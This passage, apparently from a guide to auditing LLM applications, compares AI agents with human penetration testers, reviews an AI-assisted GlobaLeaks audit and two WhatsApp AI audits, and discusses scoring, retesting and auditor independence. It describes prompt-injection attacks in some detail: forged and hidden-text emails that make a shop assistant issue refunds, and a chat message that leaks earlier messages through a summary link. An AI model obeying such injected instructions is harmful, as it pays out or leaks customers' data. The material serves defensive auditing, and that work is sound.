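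The agents and the professionals missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals took over Windows machines through a remote-control page. ARTEMIS struggled with the page's graphical interface, reported some minor faults there and moved on. It also mistook failed logins for successful ones because the server returned a normal status code when redirecting it to the login page. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals exploited. Modern browsers refused to load the server's page, so the professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS reached it from the command line.

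In a follow-up, Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, and it found each at least once. This suggests its main difficulty was knowing where to look. The experiment had few participants and less time than the usual one or two weeks, and the university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* reports a similar pattern. The security company and its partner Irregular built ten websites, each with a flaw based on a real case, and models from mid to late 2025 solved nine of them. When the agents had to search the whole domain without a specific target, they solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. In a real investigation, an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding how an intruder got in, while a person found the open page in about five minutes.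 The comparison was uneven, because the agent started from five directories found by an earlier search, while the person ran a new search with a much longer word list. Even so, the person reconsidered the starting point and the agent never did.

At a Hack The Box competition in November 2025, teams with AI support solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the advantage shrank to 1.69 times. The only team to finish all 36 challenges was human-only, and the best AI-supported team solved 32 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). Competition results may also overstate how well agents perform in practice. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns that systems chosen for their scores on single-goal exercises can fail unnoticed on realistic targets with many vulnerabilities.

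A review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 found that much of the trouble AI agents have in penetration tests occurs between the stages of an attack. Agents handle single steps well but lose track of which passwords, sessions and machines belong together, according to *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026). In one benchmark in the review, the success rate for a complete attack was 31%. A specialised research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory networks, so the weakness may lie partly in how developers build the agents. The reviewers also warn against letting the same model carry out an action and decide whether it worked.

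### The AI-assisted audit of GlobaLeaks

GlobaLeaks is free software for receiving reports from whistleblowers. At least six firms audited it between 2013 and 2024, and its developers made 183 changes in the month before the next review. In June 2026 the Italian firm ISGroup examined the source code with commercial language models, to see what an attacker could find by paying for access to them. *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?* (Ongaro and Fiorillo, 2026) is a 400-page report on the work.

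The reviewers first asked the models to examine one component at a time, which mainly produced findings limited to that component. They then chose 40 categories from a public list of software weaknesses, such as authentication errors, and had a model search the entire code for one category per run. Each run took about two to seven hours and required the model to connect distant parts of the code. Human reviewers then traced each candidate finding through the source, removed duplicates, reproduced the behaviour where useful and judged the severity. The GlobaLeaks developers took part in a second round of checks, but ISGroup kept the final decision.

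The result was 110 records: 29 vulnerabilities, 12 ways to overload the service, 42 suggestions for strengthening it and 27 candidates that the reviewers rejected but left in the report. Only two were high severity. In one, anyone with access to an open session could change the password without knowing the old one. In the other, a user whom an administrator had disabled could get back in by resetting the account.

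Some findings depended on what the software is for. For example, an employee who decides whether to reveal a whistleblower's identity sees the name of the colleague asking for it, but colleagues can change their displayed names, so a dishonest one could pose as someone else. This is close to a business-rule flaw, and it suggests that models can find such flaws when people give them a written threat model.

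Using the models cost about $3,140, or $77 for each vulnerability or overload problem. That excludes the human work, which Ongaro and Fiorillo do not price. The 27 rejected candidates don't give the rate of false alarms, because the reviewers had already discarded many others. No team without AI examined the same code for comparison, and the models may have learned about earlier audits in training. The developers' announcement (GlobaLeaks, 2026) credits community members and users as well as ISGroup for the 29 vulnerabilities, so the cost per finding is even less certain.

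### How much an audit can leave to software

The best argument for a mostly automated audit is that human testers miss a lot. In the university trial, most of the professionals' findings were each made by only one or two of them, so a client who hired any one professional would have missed most of what the group found. Software can also repeat its tests after every update, while few developers can afford a team of experts each month.

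Automated testing is getting cheaper and better. The security firm Doyensec manually checked the findings of two commercial AI testing services on Fider, an open-source feedback tool, and confirmed 17 of 19 from one and 24 of 25 from the other. Each scan cost $4,000. Hacktron, a competitor that relays these figures, ran its own tool for $350 and confirmed 27 of 31 findings itself. The tool missed two of ten security flaws that Fider's developers had recently fixed, and it rated many others as more severe than they were.

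Trials with models from 2025 may also understate what agents can do now. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* reports a 2026 test on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with occasional human hints, gained full control through 21 of them. This skill was rare among human experts and can now be bought, though the organiser warned against expecting the same results on web applications.

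The first argument for a mostly human audit is that testing software needs a definition of success. Wiz gave its agents a secret string to find on each website, and observed that without such a clear goal they raised more false alarms and exaggerated unimportant results. In the invented audit, no automated check covered the forged email or the split refund until an expert understood why each was wrong, so more automated attempts would not have helped.

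An agent can also be manipulated, because it reads the application's code and pages, where a developer who wanted a clean report could plant misleading text. In TechRadar's *Has Windscribe quietly completed the first-ever AI VPN audit?*, Tomas Stamulis, security chief of the VPN company Surfshark, gives this kind of manipulation as a reason to keep people in charge of formal audits, though his company uses AI internally to look for flaws. Buyers also appear to have become more cautious. A Cobalt survey reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* found that fewer now rely on automation alone.

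There is now a strong case for having software do most of the search for vulnerabilities in ordinary code, provided that people check the results. For prompt injection, automated attackers are clearly better than fixed lists of attack prompts, and one good expert may be only slightly better than an automated attacker. People are hardest to replace in deciding what would count as harm and in noticing attack paths that the test plan omits. This work takes up a large share of the audit's days, even though it involves only a small share of the attack attempts.

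### A rule for dividing the days

For each path in the threat model, the auditor can ask whether someone can already define a successful attack in a form that software can check. If so, software should search that path and people should check its results. Otherwise, an expert should test the path first and hand it over to software once the check exists. Experts should spend most of their days on the paths with the most at stake and keep the last day free for turning ideas into automated test cases.

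In the hypothetical audit, software can already use unique made-up addresses to detect leaks through the chat window. There is also a check for emails with hidden instructions. But nobody has yet defined who may request a refund by email or tested how the 100-euro limit works across several refunds, so the experts concentrate on those questions.

| Expert day | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the prompt, design and code; list everything that can call the refund function | Vouchers added to the threat model |
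| 2 and 3 | Examine how the email intake handles senders, replies and attachments; combine weaknesses | New finding: a forged email obtains a customer's refund as a voucher |
| 4 | Test the refund rules over several requests | New finding: split refunds avoid an employee's approval |
| 5 | Try the chat, delivery notes and help pages by hand | No new finding |
| 6 | Write automated cases for both new findings; follow up odd results | Cases and checks for the retest |

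On the first evening, the experts also start AI agents that search the source code for one category of weakness per run, as in the GlobaLeaks audit. They read the results the next morning, before choosing which parts of the email intake to examine. This takes up some of the six days, but less than reading all of the code themselves would.

The split between automated and expert testing should depend on the application. A chatbot that only answers questions from public help pages has few business rules and no tools, so two expert days might be enough. A browser assistant like Comet can act in any account where the user is logged in, and its developer cannot list all the pages it will read. For that kind of product, the auditor should move days from the fixed attack library to expert testing.

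## Rating, reporting and retesting the findings

By the end of the expert testing, the invented auditor has five findings: the three weaknesses from the automated run, the forged email and the split refunds. Four of the 20 days remain, three for the report and one for the retest. The report has to enable the retailer to reproduce each weakness, decide how urgent it is and work out what to change.

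### What a usable finding contains

A finding about ordinary code can be short. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, examined the service behind WhatsApp's AI message summaries. Before starting, the service was supposed to compare its model and prompt files with a signed record. When the testers altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the service started anyway. One run proved the flaw, and anyone could repeat the test after the fix.

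The invented refund attack sometimes fails, so one run is not enough. The seven hidden-text cases succeeded in 50 of 70 attempts, but the auditor picked them from 400 cases because they had worked, so that rate probably overstates the attack's reliability. For the report, the testers choose the email that a criminal could most easily write and run it 40 more times. It obtains a refund 14 times (35%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 51%. Because that range is wide, the report shouldn't say the attack works "a third of the time" without giving the count.

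| Part of the finding | What the invented auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Affected version | Versions of the code, system prompt and model; dates of the tests |
| Conditions | The sender needs an email account and the number of a paid order, but no inside knowledge |
| Evidence | The exact email, the logged request from the model and the entry in the payment record |
| Success count | 14 of 40 attempts with this email; six other texts also worked at least once |
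| Consequence | An unauthorised refund of up to 100 euros per order |
| Cause | The refund function pays whenever the model asks, without checking that the customer wanted a refund |
| Fix | The customer confirms each refund in their account, and the refund function refuses to pay without that confirmation |
| Condition for closing | No route to a payment, by card or voucher, avoids the check |

The auditor should take the most care over the cause, because if they write only "prompt injection", the retailer will probably edit the prompt. The entry above instead directs the developers to a function they control.

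The fix also has to cover related findings. A check for a refund request would not stop the forged email, but requiring the customer to confirm the refund in their account would, unless the attacker had broken into the account. A customer could still split a 300-euro refund into three, so that finding needs its own limit on the total refunded per order.

Some fixes take months, so a good recommendation includes something to do in the meantime. Hess and colleagues divide most of their recommendations into short-term and long-term steps. For a settings file through which an intruder could run code, they advised Meta to extract only the values it needed and, in the long term, to stop passing outside data to programs in that way. The hypothetical retailer can turn off refunds by email the day it learns of the problem and add the confirmation step later.

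### Severity when success is a matter of chance

Many auditors rate weaknesses with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the incident-response association FIRST maintains. The auditor answers fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the system, what access the attacker needs and how much damage the attack can do to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still common, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high and 9.0 or above are critical.

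CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. The closest is "attack complexity", which is high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An assessor could rate it high because the model's randomness is such a condition, or low because sending another email is easy. The damage is just as hard to classify. An unauthorised refund is a loss of integrity, but CVSS doesn't measure loss in money, so one assessor may rate the loss low because each refund is small, and another may rate it high because the attacker can repeat it.

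For an attack that comes over the network and needs neither an account nor any action by a victim, the formula gives these scores:

| | Low attack complexity | High attack complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss of integrity | 5.3 (medium) | 3.7 (low) |
| High loss of integrity | 7.5 (high) | 5.9 (medium) |

An assessor could therefore defend a low, medium or high rating for the same finding. An attack that works 1% of the time could get the same score as one that works 90% of the time. Version 4.0 lets the assessor record that an attack may need several attempts, but only as a yes or no.

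OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to account for the risk an AI agent adds to a vulnerability. Version 0.5, from 2025, uses ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and unpredictable behaviour. The assessor scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the scores. The assessor then averages this total with the CVSS score and multiplies the result by a number that reflects how far attackers already exploit the weakness.

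This makes the assessor consider what the agent can do, which CVSS does not. However, the average can make a finding look less serious after the assessor has taken the agent into account. Suppose the invented assistant gets 4 points for its tools, autonomy and other properties, and the multiplier is 1. A CVSS score of 5.3 then becomes (5.3 + 4) / 2 = 4.65. The factor for unpredictability doesn't solve the problem of chance either, because it describes the agent in general and has the same value for an attack that works half the time and one that almost never works.

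An auditor can make a finding more useful by stating the success rate, the loss from one success and the number of attempts an attacker could make before someone notices. At a 35% success rate, each email in the invented attack costs the retailer up to 35 euros on average. The expected loss is therefore at most 350 euros if the retailer notices after ten emails, and at most 35,000 euros if it notices after a thousand.

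The leak of customers' addresses needs a different calculation, because the retailer can't take back an address once a stranger has it. The rating should depend mostly on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Even at a 1% success rate per attempt, that chance is nearly 100% after a thousand attempts, so a low success rate should hardly reduce the rating unless something limits the number of attempts. The hypothetical auditor rates this leak high, but rates the disclosed system prompt low because it contains only general guidance.

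### Fixes in prompts and fixes in code

In 2025, the security firm NCC Group carried out the second audit of WhatsApp's AI summaries. Its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), describes filters, extra training and similar safety mechanisms as additional layers of defence, not as firm security boundaries. It recommends designing the application on the assumption that hostile text may manipulate the model. One suggestion is to reduce the model's permissions automatically when it reads data from an untrusted source.

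The invented retailer could respond to the refund attack in several ways:

| Fix | How to retest it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: tell the model to ignore instructions in emails | Repeat the old attacks many times and write new ones | Attacks in wordings that nobody tried |
| Filter: remove hidden text before the model reads an email | Hide text in different ways and check in the logs what reached the model | Attacks in visible text, such as the forged email |
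| Permission: withdraw the refund tool while the model handles email | Ask for a refund during such a session and confirm that the server refuses | Refunds through the chat window and delivery notes |
| Code: require confirmation in the customer's account | Read every route to a payment, then call the function without confirmation | Errors in the check; attackers who control the account |

The prompt change is the quickest option and may be worth making because it prevents other attacks, but it should not be the reason for closing the finding.

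Suppose the retailer adds the instruction, the testers send the same email another 40 times, and every attempt fails. The change has clearly helped, because an email that still worked 35% of the time would fail 40 times in a row only about once in 30 million retests. But by the zero-success bound from the automated run, the success rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, a thousand emails would obtain about 70 refunds, worth up to 7,000 euros. If the true rate were 2%, there would be a 45% chance of all 40 attempts failing.

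More attempts could lower the bound, but only for that email. Whoever writes the next email may have read the new instruction, because the assistant sometimes reveals its prompt.

The check in the refund function allows a stronger conclusion. The testers list every piece of code that can make a payment, including the voucher route, and verify that each one goes through the check and that the model cannot create the confirmation itself. If both conditions hold, a persuasive email may still lead the model to request a refund, but the function won't pay without the confirmation.

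The WhatsApp audit by Hess and colleagues shows that reading the code is not quite enough. The configuration of the file check described above included a line that should have prevented the service from starting after a failure. The tool that built the system ignored that line, which the testers discovered only when they tested it. WhatsApp's app also checked that the server's firmware met a minimum version, but it took the version number from a report that compromised firmware could falsify.

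The auditor in this example therefore reads the refund check, then tries to bypass it on the updated test copy. The testers call the function without confirmation, with another customer's confirmation and with the same confirmation twice. They also send two requests at once, in case both pass before the function records the first payment. A few tests are enough because they confirm what the code already shows, whereas the only evidence for the prompt change is 40 failed emails.

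### The day of the retest

The auditor has only one of the 20 days for the retest, so they have to ask in advance what has changed. The retailer sends a list of the changes, the new versions of the code and prompt, and access to the updated copy. If the model provider has replaced the model in the meantime, the testers also run the old attacks against the old code with the new model, to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the retailer's changes.

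During the retest, the saved attacks run in the background while the testers read the code, with the same judge and definition of success as before. In the afternoon, an expert who knows the fixes tries new ways around them. The retest should also include ordinary customer requests, because a prompt that makes the assistant refuse all refunds would stop the attack but make the product useless.

Each finding's status should have a date and a reason. "Fixed" can mean that the testers read the new code, repeated an attack or heard about a change from the developer. A label alone can confuse readers, as one did in Cure53's ExpressAI audit. The invented auditor marks the refund finding "closed" only if the code check is in place. If the retailer changes only the prompt, the entry reads "reduced: 0 successes in 40 attempts, cause still present".

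A retest also covers much less than the original audit. In Hess and colleagues' project, the fix reviews took five engineer-days, compared with 12 engineer-weeks for the main work, and covered specific parts of the code and configuration. Such a review can show that a fix works, but it may well miss a new flaw that the fix introduced elsewhere.

### Two audits of WhatsApp's private AI processing

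Meta hired NCC Group and Trail of Bits, the firm that tested the Comet browser, to examine Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's AI summaries. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta normally can't read them, but a model on Meta's servers has to read the messages it summarises. Private Processing therefore runs the model in protected virtual machines meant to keep the messages secret even from Meta's staff.

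Before a phone sends any messages, it requests an attestation from the server, which is a signed statement of the software running on the protected machine. Cloudflare signs the fingerprints of approved software, and the phone won't connect if the attestation doesn't match one of them. Another company, Fastly, relays the request so that Meta doesn't learn which user sent it.

Both firms had access to the source code, and their final reports have the same date in August 2025.

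| | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 115 person-days, including retests | 12 engineer-weeks (about 60 days), plus five days of fix review |
| Main period | First half of 2025 | February 2025 |
| Findings | 21 | 28 |
| High | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 14 | 4 |
| Informational | 4 | 12 |

It would be wrong, or at least premature, to conclude from the totals alone that Trail of Bits found more in half the time, or that NCC Group saw a much safer product.

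A finding on one list can be treated as the same as a finding on the other if a single fix would resolve both. Seven pairs meet this rule.

| Weakness | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Meta supplied the relay's encryption keys itself, so it could give one user a different key and recognise their requests | Medium, fixed | Medium, resolved |
| Phones accepted old server software indefinitely, even if it had known flaws | Medium, fixed | Informational, resolved |
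| Phones did not compare the reported firmware version with the one in the processor's certificate | Low, fixed | High, resolved |
| Phones accepted a valid signature for the wrong kind of software | Low, fixed | High, resolved |
| The protected machine loaded settings that the attestation did not cover | Low, fixed | High, resolved |
| Phones trusted any suitable AMD processor, not only Meta's | Low, not fixed | High, partly resolved |
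| The length of an encrypted reply could reveal something about its content | Informational, risk accepted | Low, unresolved |

The firms gave the same rating to only one of the seven weaknesses. NCC Group gave a low rating to four that Trail of Bits rated high.

Much of the difference between the two firms' ratings comes from their scales. Trail of Bits rates severity by the possible damage and lists the difficulty of an attack separately. NCC Group combines the damage, the difficulty and other factors in one overall rating. Hess and colleagues gave the firmware problem high severity and high difficulty. Bakos Lang and colleagues also rated its impact as high, but considered it hard to exploit and rated it low overall. The two teams agreed about the facts, although a reader who saw only the final ratings would think otherwise.

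NCC Group's overall rating is also hard to reconstruct. The problem with old server software has the same two component ratings as the firmware problem, high impact and low exploitability, but was rated medium overall. NCC Group allows for other factors in the overall rating but doesn't say which ones made the difference. An auditor who publishes a combined rating should explain such cases in a sentence.

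The disagreement about the settings file is more substantial. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group observed that someone could change network addresses and port numbers in the file without detection, and rated the impact low. Hess and colleagues found that the same file could make the machine load a malicious program with full privileges, while the attestation still appeared valid to the phone. Meta addressed both risks by accepting only certain settings and limiting their values to at most 50 harmless characters. NCC Group had identified what needed fixing, but its low rating gave Meta little reason to fix it quickly.

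### What the overlap can show

Seven findings matched, which is a third of NCC Group's total and a quarter of Trail of Bits'. Together, the firms reported 42 different weaknesses, so a client who had hired only one firm would have missed many of them.

Biologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and count the marked ones in the next catch. If Trail of Bits found seven of NCC Group's 21 weaknesses, it presumably found about a third of all the weaknesses, so its 28 findings would imply a total of 84. Together, the two firms would have found half of these.

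The method assumes that both teams examined the same things, and they did not. Trail of Bits did not review the filter that keeps private data out of the logs, and NCC Group found two problems in that filter. Trail of Bits also excluded prompt injection, which accounts for another of NCC Group's findings. Without these three findings, the estimate falls to 72. The method also assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If both teams noticed the obvious ones, the true total would be higher than the estimate. The numbers are too uncertain to support any total, but they make it implausible that either list was complete.

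The firms also had different ideas of what belongs in a list of findings. Trail of Bits listed a finding, rated high, that outsiders could not rebuild the server software from published source code and check that it matched. Bakos Lang and colleagues made the same criticism in a chapter on limitations, so it isn't among their 21 findings. Bakos Lang and colleagues also discussed an older version of the encryption protocol TLS and judged it secure enough, while Hess and colleagues listed it as an informational finding. Under the matching rule, neither issue counts as overlap, although both teams clearly noticed both.

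Some differences are harder to attribute to scope or style. Hess and colleagues found that the protected machines did not verify that they were communicating with a genuine Nvidia graphics processor in its secure mode. A malicious device could have posed as one and recorded the data. NCC Group's scope included the configuration of these processors, but its closest finding was a request to document the network connections used to verify them. Meta was changing the code throughout the period, so the teams may have seen different versions, and the reports aren't enough to judge fairly which team was more thorough.

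Marking a finding as fixed can hide how much exposure remains. NCC Group recorded the problem with old server software as fixed on 10 April, when phones accepted signatures up to 90 days old, although its own recommendation had mentioned about a week as common in a similar setting. Trail of Bits reviewed fixes later that month and described a limit of three weeks for the machines' software. Both firms called the issue closed, but the 90-day limit would have given an attacker much longer to use an outdated version.

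### Why NCC Group considered prompt injection a minor risk

Bakos Lang and colleagues accept that anyone who writes in a chat can try to manipulate its summary, but they do not consider this a serious risk to the service. The model has no access to sensitive functions, so they think the worst result is an incorrect summary. Other members of the chat would also probably notice a message full of instructions to an AI.

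The first part of this argument is sound, and it explains why the same attack matters more for the invented shop assistant, which can pay out money. But one of NCC Group's own findings shows that what the model can read matters too, not just which tools it has. Someone who joins a group chat late may not see the earlier messages, while the model can read them when it summarizes the chat for a member who joined earlier. The newcomer could write a message that makes the model put parts of the old conversation into a web link in that summary. If the earlier member clicked the link, their phone would send those parts to the newcomer's server.

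The attack didn't require the model to have a tool, because WhatsApp turned the model's text into a clickable link. NCC Group rated the impact high, the exploitability low and the finding low overall. Meta then disabled links in summaries on both Android and iOS. This fix is outside the model, so an attacker may still be able to manipulate the summary, but tapping the address no longer sends anything. A victim could still copy the address into a browser, but is much less likely to do that by accident.

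After that change, the argument is fairly convincing for the service as it stood. A false summary can still mislead someone, and how much this matters depends on what people use summaries for. Bakos Lang and colleagues also warn that the risk would grow if the service began to read images, because an attacker could hide instructions in a picture that an unsuspecting user forwards to the chat. The attacker then wouldn't need to be in the chat, and the other members would see nothing suspicious.

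Neither audit gives a success rate for prompt injection against the summariser. This matters less for NCC Group's argument than it would elsewhere, because the argument relies on a successful injection having limited consequences, not on the model resisting injection. If Meta later gave the model a tool for sending messages or opening web pages, the conclusion would no longer hold, and the audit contains no measurements that could support it instead.

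### "All identified issues were addressed"

In April 2026, CyberInsider (2026) reported on the Trail of Bits audit and stated that Meta had addressed all identified issues before the feature's release. Further down, the same article says that Meta resolved most of them. The table in Trail of Bits' own report is more precise:

| Severity | Resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
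| High | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| All | 16 | 4 | 8 |

Meta replied in writing to all 12 findings that remained fully or partly open, so "addressed" is true if a written reply counts. Most readers would take it to mean "fixed", which is false for these 12. The eight unresolved findings are less serious than they sound, because all were rated low or informational. One concerned the risk that a future quantum computer could decrypt recorded traffic.

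The two partly resolved findings with a high rating matter more. The first was that phones trusted any suitable AMD processor. Researchers had already extracted signing keys from some of them, and an insider could have used one to run a fake server. Meta began publishing the identities of its approved machines in an external log, which makes misuse easier to detect, but Hess and colleagues pointed out that outsiders still could not verify those machines' integrity. The second was that the server software was difficult to rebuild from source code. Meta improved its internal controls, but independent researchers still couldn't confirm by reading published code that the software did nothing else.

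Both weaknesses concern the promise that users don't have to trust Meta's staff. A customer who cares about that promise should read these two entries before the total of resolved issues. The article appeared more than seven months after the final report, and Meta may have made further changes in between.

### How many findings companies repair

According to the auditors' tables, Meta fixed 16 of NCC Group's 21 findings (76%) and resolved 16 of Trail of Bits' 28 (57%). The security company Cobalt reports a lower repair rate of 38.4% for LLM findings in its 2026 penetration testing data. Cobalt's rate may be closer to ordinary practice, because few companies commission two large audits of one feature and publish them, and companies are more likely to publish an audit after they have repaired the worst problems.

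The gap is only a rough indication, because a repair rate depends on how long after the test repairs are counted, whether partial fixes qualify and whether the total includes informational findings. Counting only the high and medium findings in the Trail of Bits audit would raise Meta's rate from 57% to 83%. Severity figures from many tests have the same weakness, since a firm using NCC Group's severity scale would report far fewer serious flaws than one using Trail of Bits' scale, even for the same product.

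Cobalt's separate report on automation surveys opinions and doesn't measure repairs. Infosecurity Magazine reported the survey under a headline saying that trust in automated scanning for AI vulnerabilities had collapsed to 9%. Cobalt sells tests led by people, so it benefits when buyers distrust automation and when unrepaired flaws look common. That is no reason to dismiss its data, but the survey doesn't measure how many flaws an automated tool would miss. The repair rate also doesn't identify whether people or software found the flaws that companies left open.

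## What makes an audit credible to customers

A company buying an LLM application often sees only a short summary letter about the audit or a badge on the vendor's website. Suppose the invented retailer licenses its support assistant to other shops and writes to an interested buyer that independent specialists ran 4,000 simulated attacks, that the assistant resisted 98% of them, and that the retailer has addressed all high-risk findings. All of this could be true, but the buyer wouldn't learn that some of the 80 successful attacks revealed customers' addresses, or that an expert obtained vouchers with a forged email that no automated case covered. The buyer also wouldn't know whether the retailer had done more to address the findings than add a sentence to the prompt.

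The buyer needs to know four things, and different documents answer them.

| Question | Where to find the answer | What evasion looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Did the auditor test the right thing? | Scope statement and threat model, with versions, tools and exclusions | "We had our AI audited", with no product or version |
| Did the auditor test it well? | Methods section, with person-days, access, attack cases, attempts and checks on the judge | One large number of attacks, or a percentage blocked |
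| Could the auditor report freely? | The contract, or the auditor's signed statement of who paid and who could edit or withhold the report | A summary written by the vendor; "independent experts" with no names |
| Does the result still apply? | Retest letter and a list of changes since the test | A badge with no date |

A percentage of blocked attacks is especially easy to raise without fixing anything. If the invented retailer added 4,000 old attacks that its assistant already resists, the figure would rise from 98% to 99% even though every weakness remained. The number of attack cases that worked at least once, 12 of 400, is harder to dilute without readers noticing, particularly if the report lists the cases by entry point.

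A detailed report on an unfixed weakness helps attackers, so vendors have a good reason not to publish everything. They can still let a serious buyer read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, or at least provide a table of every finding with its severity and status. In Meta's WhatsApp audit, such a table showed that some findings described as "addressed" had not been fixed.

### Why the vendor chooses and pays the auditor

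Vendors usually hire the auditor because they own the code, must permit the attacks and gain the most from a good result. Buyers also have little reason to pay for their own audits. If ten shops each commissioned the hypothetical 20-day audit, they would pay for 200 days of work and learn mostly the same things.

Companies also commonly choose and pay their own auditors in financial accounting, food safety and environmental regulation. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how this affects auditors. A client can look for a firm that will give a favourable report, so a reputation for leniency brings in business. Clients who care only about the result also have no reason to pay for careful measurements, and the cheapest auditor may be one who skips them.

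A further problem in AI is that some auditors also build AI. The UK standards body BSI says that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance services and that AI developers provide many of those services.

Auditors can criticize the clients who pay them. Trail of Bits reported eight high-severity findings to Meta, which was paying for the work. But the client generally decides whether to publish the report, so a vendor could commission two audits and show buyers only the more favorable one.

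### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

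Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of 473 plants, which they selected at random. The other 240 continued as before. For the selected plants, the experiment made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, called back-checks.
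- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Plant chose and paid | Random assignment and central pay |
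|---|---|---|
| Readings of airborne particles that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| The same share according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means 75% to 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, while 59% of back-checks found levels above it. The regulator already considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

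In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported higher pollution when the plant was not paying it. This suggests that the difference did not arise simply because more honest firms joined the new system. The new system also reduced the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the selected plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to please future clients, and randomly assigning auditors would achieve little on its own if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. They also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

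### How far the result carries over

A pollution reading can be compared with a second reading taken a few days later. LLM auditors could easily copy this part of the experiment. A second firm could randomly draw 80 of the 400 attack cases in the invented audit and run each ten times on the same version. At the speed of the main run, these 800 attempts would take less than an hour. Comparing the results with the original ones would probably reveal fabricated logs or a judge that missed many successful attacks.

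Having a second firm recheck 80 of the 400 cases would not reveal what the first auditor left out. If none of the 400 cases arrived by email, none of the 80 would either. Gujarat's auditors falsified a number that the rules required them to measure, but a security auditor can please a client while reporting every number honestly, by accepting a narrow scope, choosing the lowest defensible rating, or closing a finding after a change to the prompt. The second firm would therefore need to write some of its own attack cases and rate a few findings without seeing the original ratings.

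Software buyers also have less power over vendors than Gujarat's regulator had over plants. The regulator could cut off a plant's water and electricity, and in the year before the experiment it had done so to about one plant in ten. A software buyer can only refuse to buy, so more honest audits won't make products safer if buyers accept any letter with an auditor's logo.

Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors, but the experiment is strong evidence that honest reporting depends on who hires and pays the auditor, and that official approval and rotation rules may not be enough. A large buyer or an app marketplace could adopt much of the Gujarat system by choosing auditors from a list and charging vendors a fixed fee. A small buyer can't do that, but can ask how many days the auditor worked, since a two-day audit of an agent with access to customers' mailboxes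 can't have examined much.

### Proposals for more independent AI audits

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of the companies developing the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would be reliable enough for countries to use in verifying a treaty. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends Level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general.

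Besides products, these audits would examine a developer's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information. In an April interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) also discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. An LLM vendor could similarly turn on stricter filters for the auditor's test accounts. Gujarat's plants had a comparable opportunity to cheat because they knew each audit date in advance. Unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts would make such cheating harder.

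AVERI's levels are for companies such as OpenAI and Google, and a shop buying a support assistant can't demand that kind of access. But the shop can still use the idea that auditors should state how much confidence their findings support. "We found no way to obtain a refund" is stronger evidence from testers who read the refund code than from testers who saw only the chat window.

Several proposed laws would have private organisations certify AI developers, with the developers typically choosing and paying their certifier. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a design flaw and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, under which an insurer that misjudged a developer's risk would lose its own money.

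### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

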